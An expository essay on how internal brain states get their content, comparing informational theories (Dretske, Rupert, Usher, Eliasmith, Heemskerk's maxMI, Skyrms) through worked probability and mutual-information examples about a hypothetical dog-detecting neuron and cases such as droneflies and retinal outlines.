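# How internal states get their content: informational fit, function and simplicity

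## What it takes for an internal state to be about something

A theory of mental content explains how a physical state inside a brain or other system can be about something outside it. Cognitive scientists routinely attribute such states; for example, they take activity in certain cells of a rat's hippocampus to stand for places, and activity in the visual area V4 to stand for colours. It is mostly philosophers who have tried to explain what makes these attributions true.

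A cell in an animal's visual system might fire when a dog comes into view, and occasionally when a fox does, if the fox is far off or the light is poor. It seems natural to say that the cell represents dogs and fires at foxes by mistake. It could also represent dogs-or-foxes, in which case there was no mistake, or a pattern of light on the retina that dogs and distant foxes both produce. A longer recording would not show which description is right, because all three are consistent with the same firing.

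The cell is an idealisation, but some real neurons resemble it. *Differences in category information processing between areas TEO and TE* reports a few neurons in the macaque visual cortex that responded to dog images and not to cat images. In one animal, before any training with the two categories, there were three in area TEO and eight in area TE. In an older experiment, described in the review *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort images that blended gradually from cat to dog. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex responded according to how doglike each image was, while prefrontal neurons gave a two-way response, cat or dog. The content of the prefrontal response is still open, because the monkeys were looking at images, and "dog", "dog picture" and "image on the dog side of the boundary" all fit the recordings.

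What it takes for an internal state to be about something matters to cognitive science because, as Martínez points out in *Mental Representation* (2025), cognitive scientists usually explain how a system manages a task by appealing to what its internal states represent. It also bears on which systems have desires that the world can satisfy or frustrate. On the representationalist view in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), to desire something is to have an internal state with that content and the right causal powers. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that one important account of what can be harmed appeals to desires.

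### Vehicle, content and mapping

A *vehicle* is the physical state or pattern that represents something, here the cell's firing. The vehicles theorists have proposed include single neurons, the activity of whole populations of neurons and synchronised firing. Martínez notes that the word is useful because it lets people discuss such a state before deciding what it represents, or whether it represents anything.

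The *content* is what the vehicle represents. It can be an object, a property such as greenness, or a state of affairs, such as a dog being in front of the animal now. Only the last kind of content can be true or false by itself.

A *mapping* is a rule that assigns a content to each state of the system. The mapping for the cell pairs firing with a dog being present and silence with no dog being present. A rival mapping replaces "dog" with "dog or fox" in both cases. A system with more states needs a more complex rule. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) describes the philosopher Ruth Millikan's favourite case, the honeybee's waggle dance, in which the direction and length of the run correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. One rule covers every dance, including those no bee has yet performed.

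Mappings are easy to write down, and someone could map the cell's two states onto the weather. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan also calls such a mapping an interpretation function, and wants an account of what assigning contents contributes to explaining the mind, not just the assignment.

We can separate two questions about internal states. The *status question* is why a state represents anything at all. Many cognitive scientists think that activity in the primary visual cortex represents something and that the colour of a neuron does not, and they want a principled reason for the difference. The *content question* is why a state that represents something has the particular content it has, for instance why place cells represent places rather than days of the week.

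Tree rings show how the status question can be separated from the content question. The number of rings in a stump correlates well with the age of the tree, so if the rings represented anything to the tree, its age would be the obvious candidate. But nothing in the tree reads the rings, so Martínez finds it awkward to count them as representations. Cognitive scientists disagree about the status of harder cases, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and chemical signalling among bacteria. Some theorists think that one has to answer both questions together, but most of the debate has been about the content question, which is the one the dog cell raises.

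### Meaning without an interpreter

A red octagon means "stop" because people agreed that it should. Philosophers call this kind of meaning *derived*. The cell's content cannot be derived in this way, because no community ever agreed on what the cell should stand for. Appealing to somebody's intentions does not help either, because intentions also have contents, which the theory would then have to explain.

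Shea (2013) sets out the naturalist constraint in *Naturalising Representational Content*, asking for illuminating connections between content and properties that are non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative. An explanation of content can therefore appeal to causes, correlations and evolutionary histories, but it can't use terms such as "means", "believes" or "ought". *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes the goal as showing how a wholly physical agent's states could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact".

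The constraint also rules out theories on which content depends on a neuroscientist's decisions. Suppose activity in V4 represents a colour only under suitable conditions, and researchers decide which conditions are suitable. Martínez points out that such a theory would explain what the activity represents for the researchers, when the aim was to learn what it represents for the animal.

Egan doubts that explanation needs contents of this objective kind. According to *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), she holds that the mathematical function a vehicle computes is enough to explain a cognitive capacity, and that talk of content is a heuristic connecting the theory to what its readers already care about. The paper argues against her that content has a real explanatory role in some areas of cognitive neuroscience. Shea offers a more general defence. He concedes that a complete wiring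 diagram would account for every internal transition and bodily movement without mentioning content. But the diagram would be the same in any environment, so it leaves out how the system deals with the one it is in. Once a system is in a particular environment, its states correlate with some things there and not others, and it has evolved or learned to do certain tasks. These are plain facts, and if content is built from them, it is as real as they are. But nobody has yet given an account of how content is built from such facts that most philosophers accept.

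Correlation is enough for one kind of meaning. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called this *natural meaning* and gave the example of spots that mean measles. If the spots mean measles, the patient must have measles. Grice contrasted this with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full even if the conductor made a mistake and there are seats left. Sentences, like the rings, keep their meaning when they are false.

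Grice called the bell's kind of meaning nonnatural and explained it through intentions. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. This analysis does not apply to the cell, because the cell has no intentions.

Mental content is therefore like the spots in that nobody conferred it, and like the rings on the bell in that it can be false. When a fox triggers a dog representation, the result is *misrepresentation*, a state whose content does not hold. A theory that ruled this out would not be a theory of representation. According to Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Fred Dretske's pioneering definition of information had trouble with misrepresentation because it said that a state carries information about a fact only if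 it makes that fact certain.

### Measuring how much one thing tells about another

Certainty is very rare in nature, so theories that start from correlation need a measure that comes in degrees, which they take from probability theory.

The *conditional probability* of A given B is the probability of A once B is known to hold:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose an observer checks the dog cell at 1,000 moments and finds it firing at 100 of them, with a dog in view at 90 of those moments and a fox at the other 10. Then P(dog | firing), which measures how good a guide the firing is to dogs, is 90 / 100, or 0.9. If dogs were in view at 120 of the 1,000 moments, P(firing | dog), which measures how reliably dogs set the cell off, is 90 / 120, or 0.75. Theories of content differ over which of these probabilities matters.

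*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The sum runs over all the values that X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, since it takes one yes/no question to learn how it landed. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, because "heads" is already a fairly safe guess, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits, because it always lands heads.

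*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when Y is known. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) illustrates these quantities with two linked coins. Each coin alone is fair, but they land the same way 80 percent of the time. The uncertainty about the first coin is 1 bit. Once the second coin is known, the first has an 80 percent chance of matching it, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), or about 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.28 bits. It would be 0 bits if the coins were independent and 1 bit if they always matched.

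If we replace one coin with the cell and the other with the presence of a dog, the same formula measures their *informational fit*, which is the strength of the statistical dependence between a vehicle and a candidate content.

The measure differs from representation in two ways. It is symmetric, so each coin carries 0.28 bits about the other, whereas a dog does not represent the cell that fires in response to it. It also does not distinguish positive from negative correlation. Coins that landed differently 80 percent of the time would share the same 0.28 bits, so a cell that went quiet for dogs could score as well as one that fired for them. A theory can address these problems by adding a causal condition or looking at the individual probabilities, but carrying 0.28 bits about dogs is not the same as representing dogs to a small degree.

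### Three hard cases

A single internal state can have informational fit with many things. The cell's firing raises the probability that a dog is nearby, and also the probability of a lead, an owner and muddy paw prints. Shea regards this as a serious challenge for any theory based on correlation alone. Philosophers use a handful of standard cases to test whether a theory can determine which candidate is the content, and three of them recur throughout the literature.

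The fox example raises the *disjunction problem*, a name that goes back to Jerry Fodor's work in the 1980s. On the crudest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. If a fox causes the cell to fire, the cell's content becomes "dog or fox", and the firing is correct. On this theory, no state can misrepresent. Moving to probabilities does not automatically help. In the example above, P(dog | firing) is 0.9 but P(dog or fox | firing) is 1, and "A or B" can never be less probable than A.

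Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, turn the problem into an exact and deliberately lenient test. Suppose a dog and a fox are never present together, there is some chance that neither is present, and the state sometimes occurs with each. A theory passes if it selects "dog" over both "fox" and "dog or fox" on at least one assignment of probabilities that meets these conditions. Roche and Sober allow a theory to imply that some states are never false, but they rule out a theory that implies no state could be false.

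The *distality problem* concerns the chain of causes between the dog and the cell. Light from the dog forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to the firing. Why should the cell represent the dog and not the image? The image is usually the better correlate. Shea gives the example of a state that correlates roughly with predators and more tightly with a certain pattern of shadow on the retina. Roche and Sober state the point with a notion called *screening off*:

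P(firing | image and dog) = P(firing | image)

Given the presence or absence of the retinal image, the dog makes no further difference to the probability of firing. Earlier causes also raise that probability, such as an owner opening a gate to let the dog out. A good theory has to say that the state represents the dog, rather than the retinal image or the opening of the gate. Behaviour gives some reason to think that this is the right answer. A person who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would be a strange response to a state that represented only firings in the retina.

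The third case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things and so catches flies. Fodor asks us to suppose, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. "Fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" then have the same probability given the frog's internal signal, and the same mutual information with it. With the fox, the statistics differed between the candidates, even though they favoured the wrong one. Here they are identical, and further observation in that environment won't separate the candidates. The contents are still different. When an experimenter flicks a dark pellet past the frog, the signal is false if it means "fly" but true if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

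Fodor argues that the detector's *selected function*, meaning what natural selection or learning favoured it for doing, does not break the tie. On his view, snapping at flies was adaptive exactly as often as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so the two descriptions of the function are equally good. If the content depends on which description a theorist prefers, the theory again relies on an interpreter, and the naturalist constraint rules that out.

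## Choosing the content with the best statistical match

A dog cell's firing depends statistically on dogs, foxes, leads and many other things, so anyone who explains content by statistical dependence has to say which dependence counts. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the book that brought information theory into mainstream philosophy, Fred Dretske counted only perfect dependence. Later theorists dropped that requirement and looked for the candidate content with the best statistical match.

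### Dretske's demand for certainty

On Dretske's definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when two things hold:

P(s is F | r and k) = 1

P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The second line excludes facts that the receiver could have been sure of without the signal. In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) illustrates k with a flashing red light on a phone. Someone who thinks the light means either a low battery or a failing hard drive learns only that one of the two is true, but someone who knows that the light has nothing to do with the hard drive learns that the battery is low.

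A signal that carries one piece of information usually carries others. If a cell's firing guaranteed that a dog was present, it would also guarantee that an animal was present. Dretske therefore identified a signal's content with the information that is not nested in any other information the signal carries, as Cohen explains in *Information and Content*. In this example, "animal" is nested in "dog" because the presence of a dog carries the information that an animal is present, so the content is "dog".

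Dretske wanted a signal to give the receiver certainty, but his definition makes error impossible. If a fox ever sets the cell off, P(dog | firing) drops below 1, and the cell carries only the information that a dog or a fox is present, which is true. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, makes the same point with a thermometer. A column of alcohol at the 10-degree mark doesn't guarantee that the temperature is 10 degrees, because the glass might have a hole in it. The column guarantees only that one of a very long list of alternatives is true, with a different temperature for each size of hole.

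To allow for error, Dretske divided a state's history into two periods. During the first, a learning period, conditions are good and the state occurs only when dogs are present. The information the state carries during this period fixes its content. After that the content stays the same, so a fox in poor light can trigger the state and be misrepresented as a dog.

Jerry Fodor objected that this ignores what would have happened if a fox had turned up during the learning period. The cell would have fired at the fox, as it does later, so even during learning its firing didn't guarantee that a dog was there. It matched the presence of dogs only because no fox happened to come by. Dretske cannot easily dismiss this objection, because he held that information requires more than coincidence. In Cohen's example, a thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room but not of another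 room that happens to be equally warm, because only a change in its own room would move it.

Cohen lists further difficulties. Learning has no obvious end point, and defining it as the moment the state acquires its content assumes what needed explaining. Innate states have no learning period, yet they can presumably be wrong. A child can learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures, although the word means aardvarks, not pictures of them. The same difficulty applies to Freedman's monkeys, which also learned from images.

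Dretske also tried defining information relative to *channel conditions*, such as good light and an unbroken thermometer. Ryder objects that the right conditions depend on the content. Recognising a tuba takes good light and recognising a star takes darkness, so a theorist has to know what a state represents before choosing the conditions that are supposed to explain its content.

### Rupert's success rates

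A theory can allow for error if it doesn't require a state to guarantee its content. As Sober, Shapiro and Roche note in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* (2018), a state that only has to be positively correlated with its content can occur without it. But a state is positively correlated with many things, so this requirement alone doesn't determine its content.

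We can compare the proposed solutions using one set of numbers. Suppose an observer checks a dog cell on 100 occasions and finds it active on 20. Dogs are present on 20 occasions, and the cell is active on 16 of those. Four-legged animals, including the dogs, are present on 40, and the cell is active on 18. German shepherds are present on 2, and the cell is active on both.

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, compares how efficiently different kinds of thing cause a state. He is concerned with terms in the "language of thought", a hypothesised system of internal symbols, and in particular with terms for natural kinds such as tigers and gold. Each kind has a *success rate* for a given term:

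success rate = times the kind caused this term / times the kind caused any term

If members of a kind have caused a term to occur on 100 occasions, and a particular term on 45 of them, the kind's success rate for that term is 0.45. The term refers to the kind with the highest success rate for it. That rate can be low, as long as it is significantly higher than any other kind's.

A success rate is close to the forward probability P(active | dog), which is 16/20, or 0.8, in the example, but Rupert leaves out dogs that the animal failed to notice. If two of the four dogs that left the cell silent did not cause any internal term, the success rate would be 16/18, or about 0.89.

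A kind's success rate is how often noticing a member of the kind causes the term, which differs from the share of the term's occurrences that the kind causes. Rupert estimates that horses might cause only 5 percent of a person's "horse" thoughts, since most come from conversation or from other thoughts. The success rate of horses is still above 99 percent, because a person who notices a horse nearly always thinks "horse". Cows occasionally cause the same thought on a dark night, but they usually cause "cow", so their success rate for "horse" is very low and a "horse" thought caused by a cow is a mistake.

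The forward probability also deals with simple disjunctions. P(active | dog or fox) is a weighted average of the rates for dogs and for foxes, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If the cell is more likely to fire at dogs than at foxes, "dog" has a higher forward probability than "dog or fox".

Unfortunately, the same arithmetic also counts against "dog". The rate for dogs is an average over kinds of dog, so unless the cell responds to all of them equally, some kind will have a higher rate than dogs in general. In the example, the rate for German shepherds is 1. Four-legged animals have the lowest rate, 0.45, because most of them don't make the cell fire.

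Rupert discusses a closely related problem, in which the most typical-looking tigers cause "tiger" more reliably than tigers as a whole. He replies mainly that only natural kinds can be candidates, and typical-looking tigers are not a natural kind. He needs this rule anyway to exclude "horses, or cows in conditions that make them look like horses", which could have as high a success rate as horses. He defends it by arguing that such mixtures don't count as kinds in the natural sciences, and that we can explain more in psychology if we take people to be thinking about real kinds.

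It is less clear that the rule excludes German shepherds. For Rupert, a natural kind is any kind that is useful to a successful science, provided the science doesn't itself appeal to thoughts and meanings, and breeds might well be useful to geneticists. His requirement of a significant difference does more to exclude them. If a cell fired at 16 of 20 dogs, there is about a 63 percent chance that it fired at both of any two picked at random, so its firing at both of two German shepherds is very weak evidence of a difference. He also lets kinds that are roughly tied for the highest rate share the extension, so if German shepherds and dogs tie, the extension is still all dogs.

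Neither reply works if the cell keeps favouring German shepherds by a wide margin over thousands of occasions. Rupert accepts that the best test would then pick out only the kinds of dog with high rates. He suggests that a thinker can extend the term by intending it to cover the whole kind the samples belong to, but a cell has no intentions.

One might also ask why the forward probability should matter so much when different kinds of reliability suit different animals. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that an animal short of food can do well even if it attacks many things that turn out not to be prey, as long as it misses few that are. A female for whom mating with the wrong species is very harmful needs a signal she can trust when it occurs, even if she overlooks most suitable males. Rupert answers that his theory only ranks kinds against each other, so even if the female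 recognises just one suitable male in ten, suitable males can still have the highest success rate.

### Usher's two conditions

Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) adds a second comparison. In the formulation that Artiga and Sebastián give, a state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if two conditions hold:

- *Forward condition:* P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) for every other candidate Sⱼ.
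- *Backward condition:* P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) for every other representation Rⱼ.

The forward condition compares the stimuli that might cause a given state, while the backward condition compares the states that might indicate a given stimulus. Suppose an animal has a state that responds to mammals in general, but most reliably to dogs. The forward condition would allow that state to represent dogs. The backward condition prevents this if the animal also has a dog state, because a dog is more likely to be present when the dog state is active than when the mammal state is.

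Comparisons between stimuli should use forward probabilities. If we ranked stimuli by their backward probabilities, "four-legged animal" would beat "dog" by 0.9 to 0.8, and "something or other" would beat both with a probability of 1. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, also supports using forward probabilities on the grounds that some useful states produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a predator appears on 2 of 100 occasions, and a vulnerable animal's danger state is active on both and on 18 others. P(predator | active) is only 0.1, but P(active | predator) is 1, so the state can still represent predators.

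In the dog example, the forward condition on its own favours "German shepherd". The backward condition changes that result only if the animal has another state that indicates German shepherds better. Suppose it has a second cell that is active on just those two occasions. "German shepherd" now fails the backward condition for the dog cell, since P(German shepherd | active) is 0.1 for the dog cell and 1 for the second cell. But "dog" still fails the forward condition, because German shepherds trigger the dog cell more reliably than dogs do. No candidate meets both conditions, so the dog cell represents nothing.

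The two conditions don't require the candidates to exclude one another. If they did, dogs would compete with foxes and cats but not with German shepherds, and the problem would disappear. Usher's 2004 restatement of the theory describes the contrast as one with "any other kind known by the network", which still allows both dogs and German shepherds as candidates if the network knows both. Restricting the candidates to exclusive alternatives would also require a principle for choosing the level of classification, since German shepherds, poodles and terriers exclude one another just as dogs, foxes and cats do.

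On Usher's theory, a state's content can change when its responses change. He cites experiments in which Freedman and colleagues changed the task after the cat-and-dog training, so that the monkeys had to attend to other features of the same animals. Some prefrontal neurons that had responded to cats began responding to animals with long legs, so on Usher's view their content changed too. If the original training had fixed their content permanently, as Dretske's learning period would, the retrained neurons would now misrepresent the animals most of the time.

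### Averaging over all occasions

Usher bases his conditions on mutual information, but the quantity he uses concerns a single pair of events:

log₂ [P(active | S) / P(active)]

This is the number of bits by which the presence of S raises the probability that the cell is active. P(active) is the same for every candidate, so the ranking is the same as for the forward probabilities. German shepherds get log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits, and dogs get log₂(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits.

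Mutual information in the usual sense is an average over all combinations of states, weighted by how often each occurs. The dog cell, which is active on 20 percent of occasions, has an entropy of 0.722 bits. When a dog is present, the chance of activity is 0.8, which also leaves 0.722 bits. When no dog is present, the chance is 4/80, or 0.05, which leaves 0.286 bits. A dog is present one-fifth of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is

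0.2 × 0.722 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.374 bits

and the mutual information is 0.722 − 0.374, or 0.348 bits. The same calculation for the other candidates gives the last column below.

| Candidate | Present | Active when present | Forward probability | Backward probability | Single-event bits | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.348 |
| Four-legged animal | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 0.198 |
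| German shepherd | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.32 | 0.048 |

The forward probability selects "German shepherd", the backward probability selects "four-legged animal", and mutual information selects "dog". "German shepherd" scores lower than "dog" on mutual information because German shepherds account for only 2 of the 20 occasions on which the cell was active. "Four-legged animal" scores lower because so many four-legged animals don't activate the cell.

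Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, holds that the content of a neuron's responses depends on the set of causes with which those responses have the highest statistical dependence under all stimulus conditions. He defines mutual information both for single events and as an average. The average suits his theory better because he assigns content to the neuron's whole pattern of responses rather than to single responses.

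Eliasmith also requires a causal connection, which he explains as a transfer of energy from the cause to the effect. This requirement breaks the symmetry of mutual information, because light from the dog affects the cell but the cell does not affect the dog. It also excludes cases where two events are correlated only because a third event caused both.

Eliasmith's main example is a neuron called H1 in the blowfly's visual system. Researchers tethered a fly, showed it moving patterns and recorded from H1 long enough to estimate how often each velocity occurred with each number of spikes. The neuron's responses depended most on horizontal velocity across the visual field. If someone flashes a few stationary lights in quick succession, so that they seem to move, H1 also responds. On this occasion the response depends most on the flashes, so Eliasmith calls them its *referent*. But the neuron's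 content comes from all conditions taken together, so the response still means that something is moving at a certain velocity. Since nothing is moving, H1 misrepresents the flashes.

The blowfly recordings also show why Eliasmith wants researchers to look at both conditional probabilities. Neuroscientists usually present a stimulus and measure the response, which gives P(response | stimulus). The fly has only the spikes and must act on what they indicate, so it needs P(stimulus | response). The researchers got an S-shaped curve when they plotted the average number of spikes for each velocity, but a nearly straight line when they plotted the average velocity for each number of spikes. Downstream neurons could read a straight line more easily.

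### How secure is the win for "dog"?

Mutual information gives the intuitive answer in the table, but the table has only three candidates. Suppose foxes are present on 10 of the 20 occasions with a four-legged animal other than a dog, and the cell is active on 2 of those 10. "Dog or fox" then has 0.300 bits of mutual information with the cell's activity, and "fox" has none, because the cell is active when foxes are present as often as it is overall. "Dog" has the most, at 0.348 bits, so the theory passes the lenient test that Roche and Sober set.

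But if there are only 4 foxes and the cell is active at 2 of them, "dog or fox" shares 0.394 bits with the cell's activity, which is more than "dog" shares. The cell then represents dogs-or-foxes, so its responses to foxes are not mistakes, whereas a cell that responds to one fox in five represents dogs and is wrong when it responds to a fox.

The best statistical match can also be a content that is too specific. Ryder points out that the state of affairs most highly correlated with a tuba representation is likely to be something like a tuba at close range in good light. The same can happen with the average measure. Suppose that 14 of the 20 dogs were close by in good light, and that the cell was active for all 14 and for 2 of the other 6. Then "dog close by in good light" shares 0.408 bits with the cell, more than "dog" does.

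The average can also be low for the right content when that content is rare. In Usher's example, predators appear twice, and the danger state is active both times and on 18 other occasions. The dog cell has the same statistics for German shepherds, so the mutual information is the same 0.048 bits. If the grass rustled on 30 occasions, including all 20 on which the danger state was active, "rustling grass" would share 0.446 bits with the state and be a much better match than "predator". We would probably want to say that the danger state represents predators and that the dog cell does not represent German shepherds, but the statistics are identical, so something else has to limit the candidate contents.

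### Limiting the candidates

Heemskerk's theory, maxMI, combines mutual information with explicit limits of this kind. On this theory, an item E is the content of a representation R if and only if R shares mutual information with every member of a set of items, and shares more with E than with any other member. In his example, a neuron helps an animal recognise faces, and the candidate contents are the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears and the width of the mouth. The neuron's content is whichever of these shares the most mutual information with it.

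Each candidate content is a variable with a range of values. We can use mutual information to choose the variable, but it doesn't show the direction of a correlation, so we need the joint probabilities to find out which value goes with which state of the neuron.

Heemskerk sets three limits on what can enter the comparison:

- The representation can take only values that later parts of the system can use. If later areas respond to how often a cell fires and ignore the exact timing of its spikes, information in the timing does not count.
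- The external item can take only values that the animal's senses can tell apart. If an animal cannot see any difference between German shepherds and other dogs, the difference cannot be part of the content.
- The set of candidates depends on the function of the subsystem that contains the representation, meaning, roughly, what it contributes to a capacity of the whole system.

The third limit does the most to exclude "dog close by in good light". An animal can sense whether the light is good, but if the cell belongs to a subsystem that helps the animal recognise dogs at any distance and in any light, the comparison excludes lighting. This limit depends on how the capacity is described, though. Someone who describes it as "recognising dogs" already heavily favours "dog" as the content, and has to justify that description from what the animal can do, without appealing to what the cell represents.

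If several items tie for the highest mutual information with a representation, Heemskerk includes them all in that representation's "content profile". He regards this as harmless as long as the remaining vagueness doesn't undermine the explanation of the capacity.

### How neuroscientists assign contents

Heemskerk argues that neuroscientists who study how the brain recognises faces and objects already rely on maxMI without saying so. He tests this by asking how they would work if they relied on it, and he cites several of their methods as evidence.

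To compute a *spike-triggered average*, a researcher shows an animal a long series of random patterns, collects the patterns that came just before each spike and averages them. The random parts tend to cancel out, leaving the feature that drives the cell, such as a bright bar at a certain angle. A search for *maximally informative dimensions* is closer to maxMI. The researcher searches many possible stimulus features for the one whose value carries the most information about whether the cell fires.

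*Conditional mutual information* measures how much information one variable gives about another when we already know a third. In the example, once we know whether a dog is present, learning whether a four-legged animal is present adds only 0.009 bits of information about the cell, so nearly all the information the cell carries about four-legged animals comes from its response to dogs. Learning whether a dog is present adds 0.159 bits even when we already know whether a four-legged animal is present.

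All these results depend on the stimuli the researcher chooses. If dogs appeared on half of the occasions instead of a fifth, and the cell's response rates with and without a dog stayed the same, the mutual information with "dog" would rise from 0.348 to 0.480 bits. Eliasmith warns that using stimuli unlike those the animal naturally meets can give a badly distorted picture of what a neuron's responses depend on.

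The resemblance between these methods and maxMI is good evidence about how neuroscientists choose between contents, but weaker evidence about what makes a content the right one. A researcher could use the strongest correlation as a clue to content without thinking that content consists in it. Artiga and Sebastián accept that theories like maxMI may capture how neuroscientists reason, but reject them as theories of representation. Heemskerk himself grants that maxMI is of little use if the neuroscientists are on the wrong track.

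### Keeping all the probabilities

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who studies how signals acquire meaning, avoids the contest between candidates altogether. On his view, the informational content of a signal is the full list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the possible states of the world. The list, or vector, has one entry for each state:

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

The states must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so we have to divide up the 100 occasions differently. A German shepherd is present on 2, another kind of dog on 18, some other four-legged animal on 20, and no four-legged animal on 60. Among the 20 occasions on which the cell is active, the corresponding numbers are 2, 14, 2 and 2. The content of the cell's activity is then

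⟨2.32, 1.96, −1.00, −2.58⟩

The cell's activity makes a German shepherd five times as likely as before and another kind of dog nearly four times as likely. It makes some other four-legged animal half as likely and the absence of any four-legged animal one-sixth as likely. The cell is never silent when a German shepherd is present, so silence reduces the probability of a German shepherd to zero, and the corresponding entry in the vector for silence is minus infinity.

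The vector keeps the information that is lost when we pick only the best match. It shows that the cell is somewhat more sensitive to German shepherds than to other dogs, and we don't have to choose between "German shepherd" and "dog". *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (Isaac 2018) defends a related view as an account of natural meaning.

But natural meaning cannot be false, and the vector has a similar limitation. When a fox sets off the cell, nothing in the vector is wrong, because it assigns a probability of 0.1 to four-legged animals other than dogs. To call the firing a mistake, we would have to pick "dog" from the list as what the cell represents, and the vector includes no rule for doing that.

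## Where the best statistical match gives the wrong content

Theories that take a state's content to be its best statistical match allow for mistakes, but only if the state matches its content more closely than it matches anything else. Artiga and Sebastián argue that many representations don't meet this condition. Some animals are wrong more often than they are right, almost every state has causes that are closer to it than its content is, and contents and representations don't always correspond one to one.

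### When most firings are mistakes

The dronefly *Eristalis tenax* has no sting, but it looks and flies like a honeybee, and predators that avoid bees tend to avoid it too. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that 40 percent of the insects a predator meets are bees and 60 percent are droneflies, and that each kind activates a certain state in the predator's brain 60 percent of the time. In 100 encounters, the state is then active for 24 bees and 36 droneflies. The predator leaves the insect alone whenever the state is active, so the state seems to mean "bee", or perhaps "dangerous insect", which would make 36 of its 60 activations mistakes.

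Usher's forward condition excludes "bee" because it requires bees to be more likely than droneflies to activate the state, and the two are equally likely to do so. The condition could even favour "dronefly". If mimics become very common, predators benefit from risking attacks on bee-like insects, so bees may survive better by looking less like their mimics. Droneflies would then activate the state more reliably than bees do.

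Mutual information does not favor "bee" either. Suppose we add 100 occasions on which neither insect is present and the state is inactive. "Bee" then shares 0.072 bits with the state, "dronefly" shares 0.127 bits and "bee or dronefly" shares 0.396 bits. If we swapped the numbers of bees and droneflies, "bee" would share more than "dronefly". Artiga and Sebastián object to letting content depend on such numbers, since killing some bees could then change what an animal's state is about. This objection is fair against mutual information but not against forward probabilities, because the chance that a bee activates the state does not depend on how many bees there are.

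Rupert seems willing to accept a surprising content in cases like this. He considers a female whose internal state controls which males she mates with, and suggests that if the state correlates best with males of another species, it may represent those males. Artiga and Sebastián reply that an animal's behaviour would make no sense if its state had such a content. Droneflies, for example, are harmless food, so a state that meant "dronefly" would give the predator no reason to keep away. It would also be hard to explain why the predator has such a state.

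People attribute contents to internal states largely to explain behaviour. One could instead explain the avoidance by the fact that real bees stung the predator or its ancestors, and leave open what the state means, but then the content would explain none of the behaviour.

Artiga and Sebastián grant that, in a simple predator, it is plausible that the state represents only things that look like bees, in which case it is right every time. But people can think about bees, not just things that look like them, and someone could live among so many droneflies that most of their "bee" thoughts were wrong. This example is weaker against Rupert than against other theorists, because his theory covers only terms whose reference doesn't depend on the thinker's intentions. It doesn't cover "bee" for someone who intends the term to apply only to insects that make honey.

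A state might even be wrong every time it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes such an argument by the philosopher Angela Mendelovici. Suppose a state means that an object is intrinsically heavy, that is, heavy regardless of where it is. Nothing has this property, but the same objects could regularly cause the state, and the state could explain why someone expects them to be just as hard to lift on the moon. A property that nothing has shares 0 bits of information with any state, so no theory based on statistical match can assign this content directly. A defender of such a theory can reply that the state is a compound of simpler ones, as a "unicorn" thought might combine "horse" and "horn".

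### The nearer link in the chain

When a dog comes into view, it usually casts a dog-shaped outline on the retina, and the outline leads to the dog cell's firing. In the example with 100 occasions, suppose that the outline is present on 22 and that the cell is active on 19 of those. The cell is active on only 1 of the other 78 occasions, so the average uncertainty about the cell that remains once we know about the outline is

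0.22 × 0.575 + 0.78 × 0.099 = 0.204 bits

The mutual information between the outline and the cell is therefore 0.722 − 0.204 = 0.518 bits, compared with 0.348 bits for dogs. The outline also has a higher forward probability (0.86 compared with 0.80) and a higher backward probability (0.95 compared with 0.80).

Other numbers would not have put dogs ahead on mutual information, provided that the outline screens off the dog from the cell. This follows from a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. To prove it, we take the information that the dog and the outline together give about the cell and split it up in two ways:

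I(cell; outline) + I(cell; dog | outline) = I(cell; dog) + I(cell; outline | dog)

The second term on the left is zero, because the dog adds no information about the cell once we know the outline. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the outline shares at least as much information with the cell as the dog does.

The figures in the example fit such a chain if dogs cast the outline 92.5 percent of the time. The last term is then 0.518 − 0.348 = 0.170 bits. It comes from occasions when either the dog or the outline is present without the other. A dog behind a hedge may cast no outline and a stuffed dog may cast one, and in both cases the cell follows the outline.

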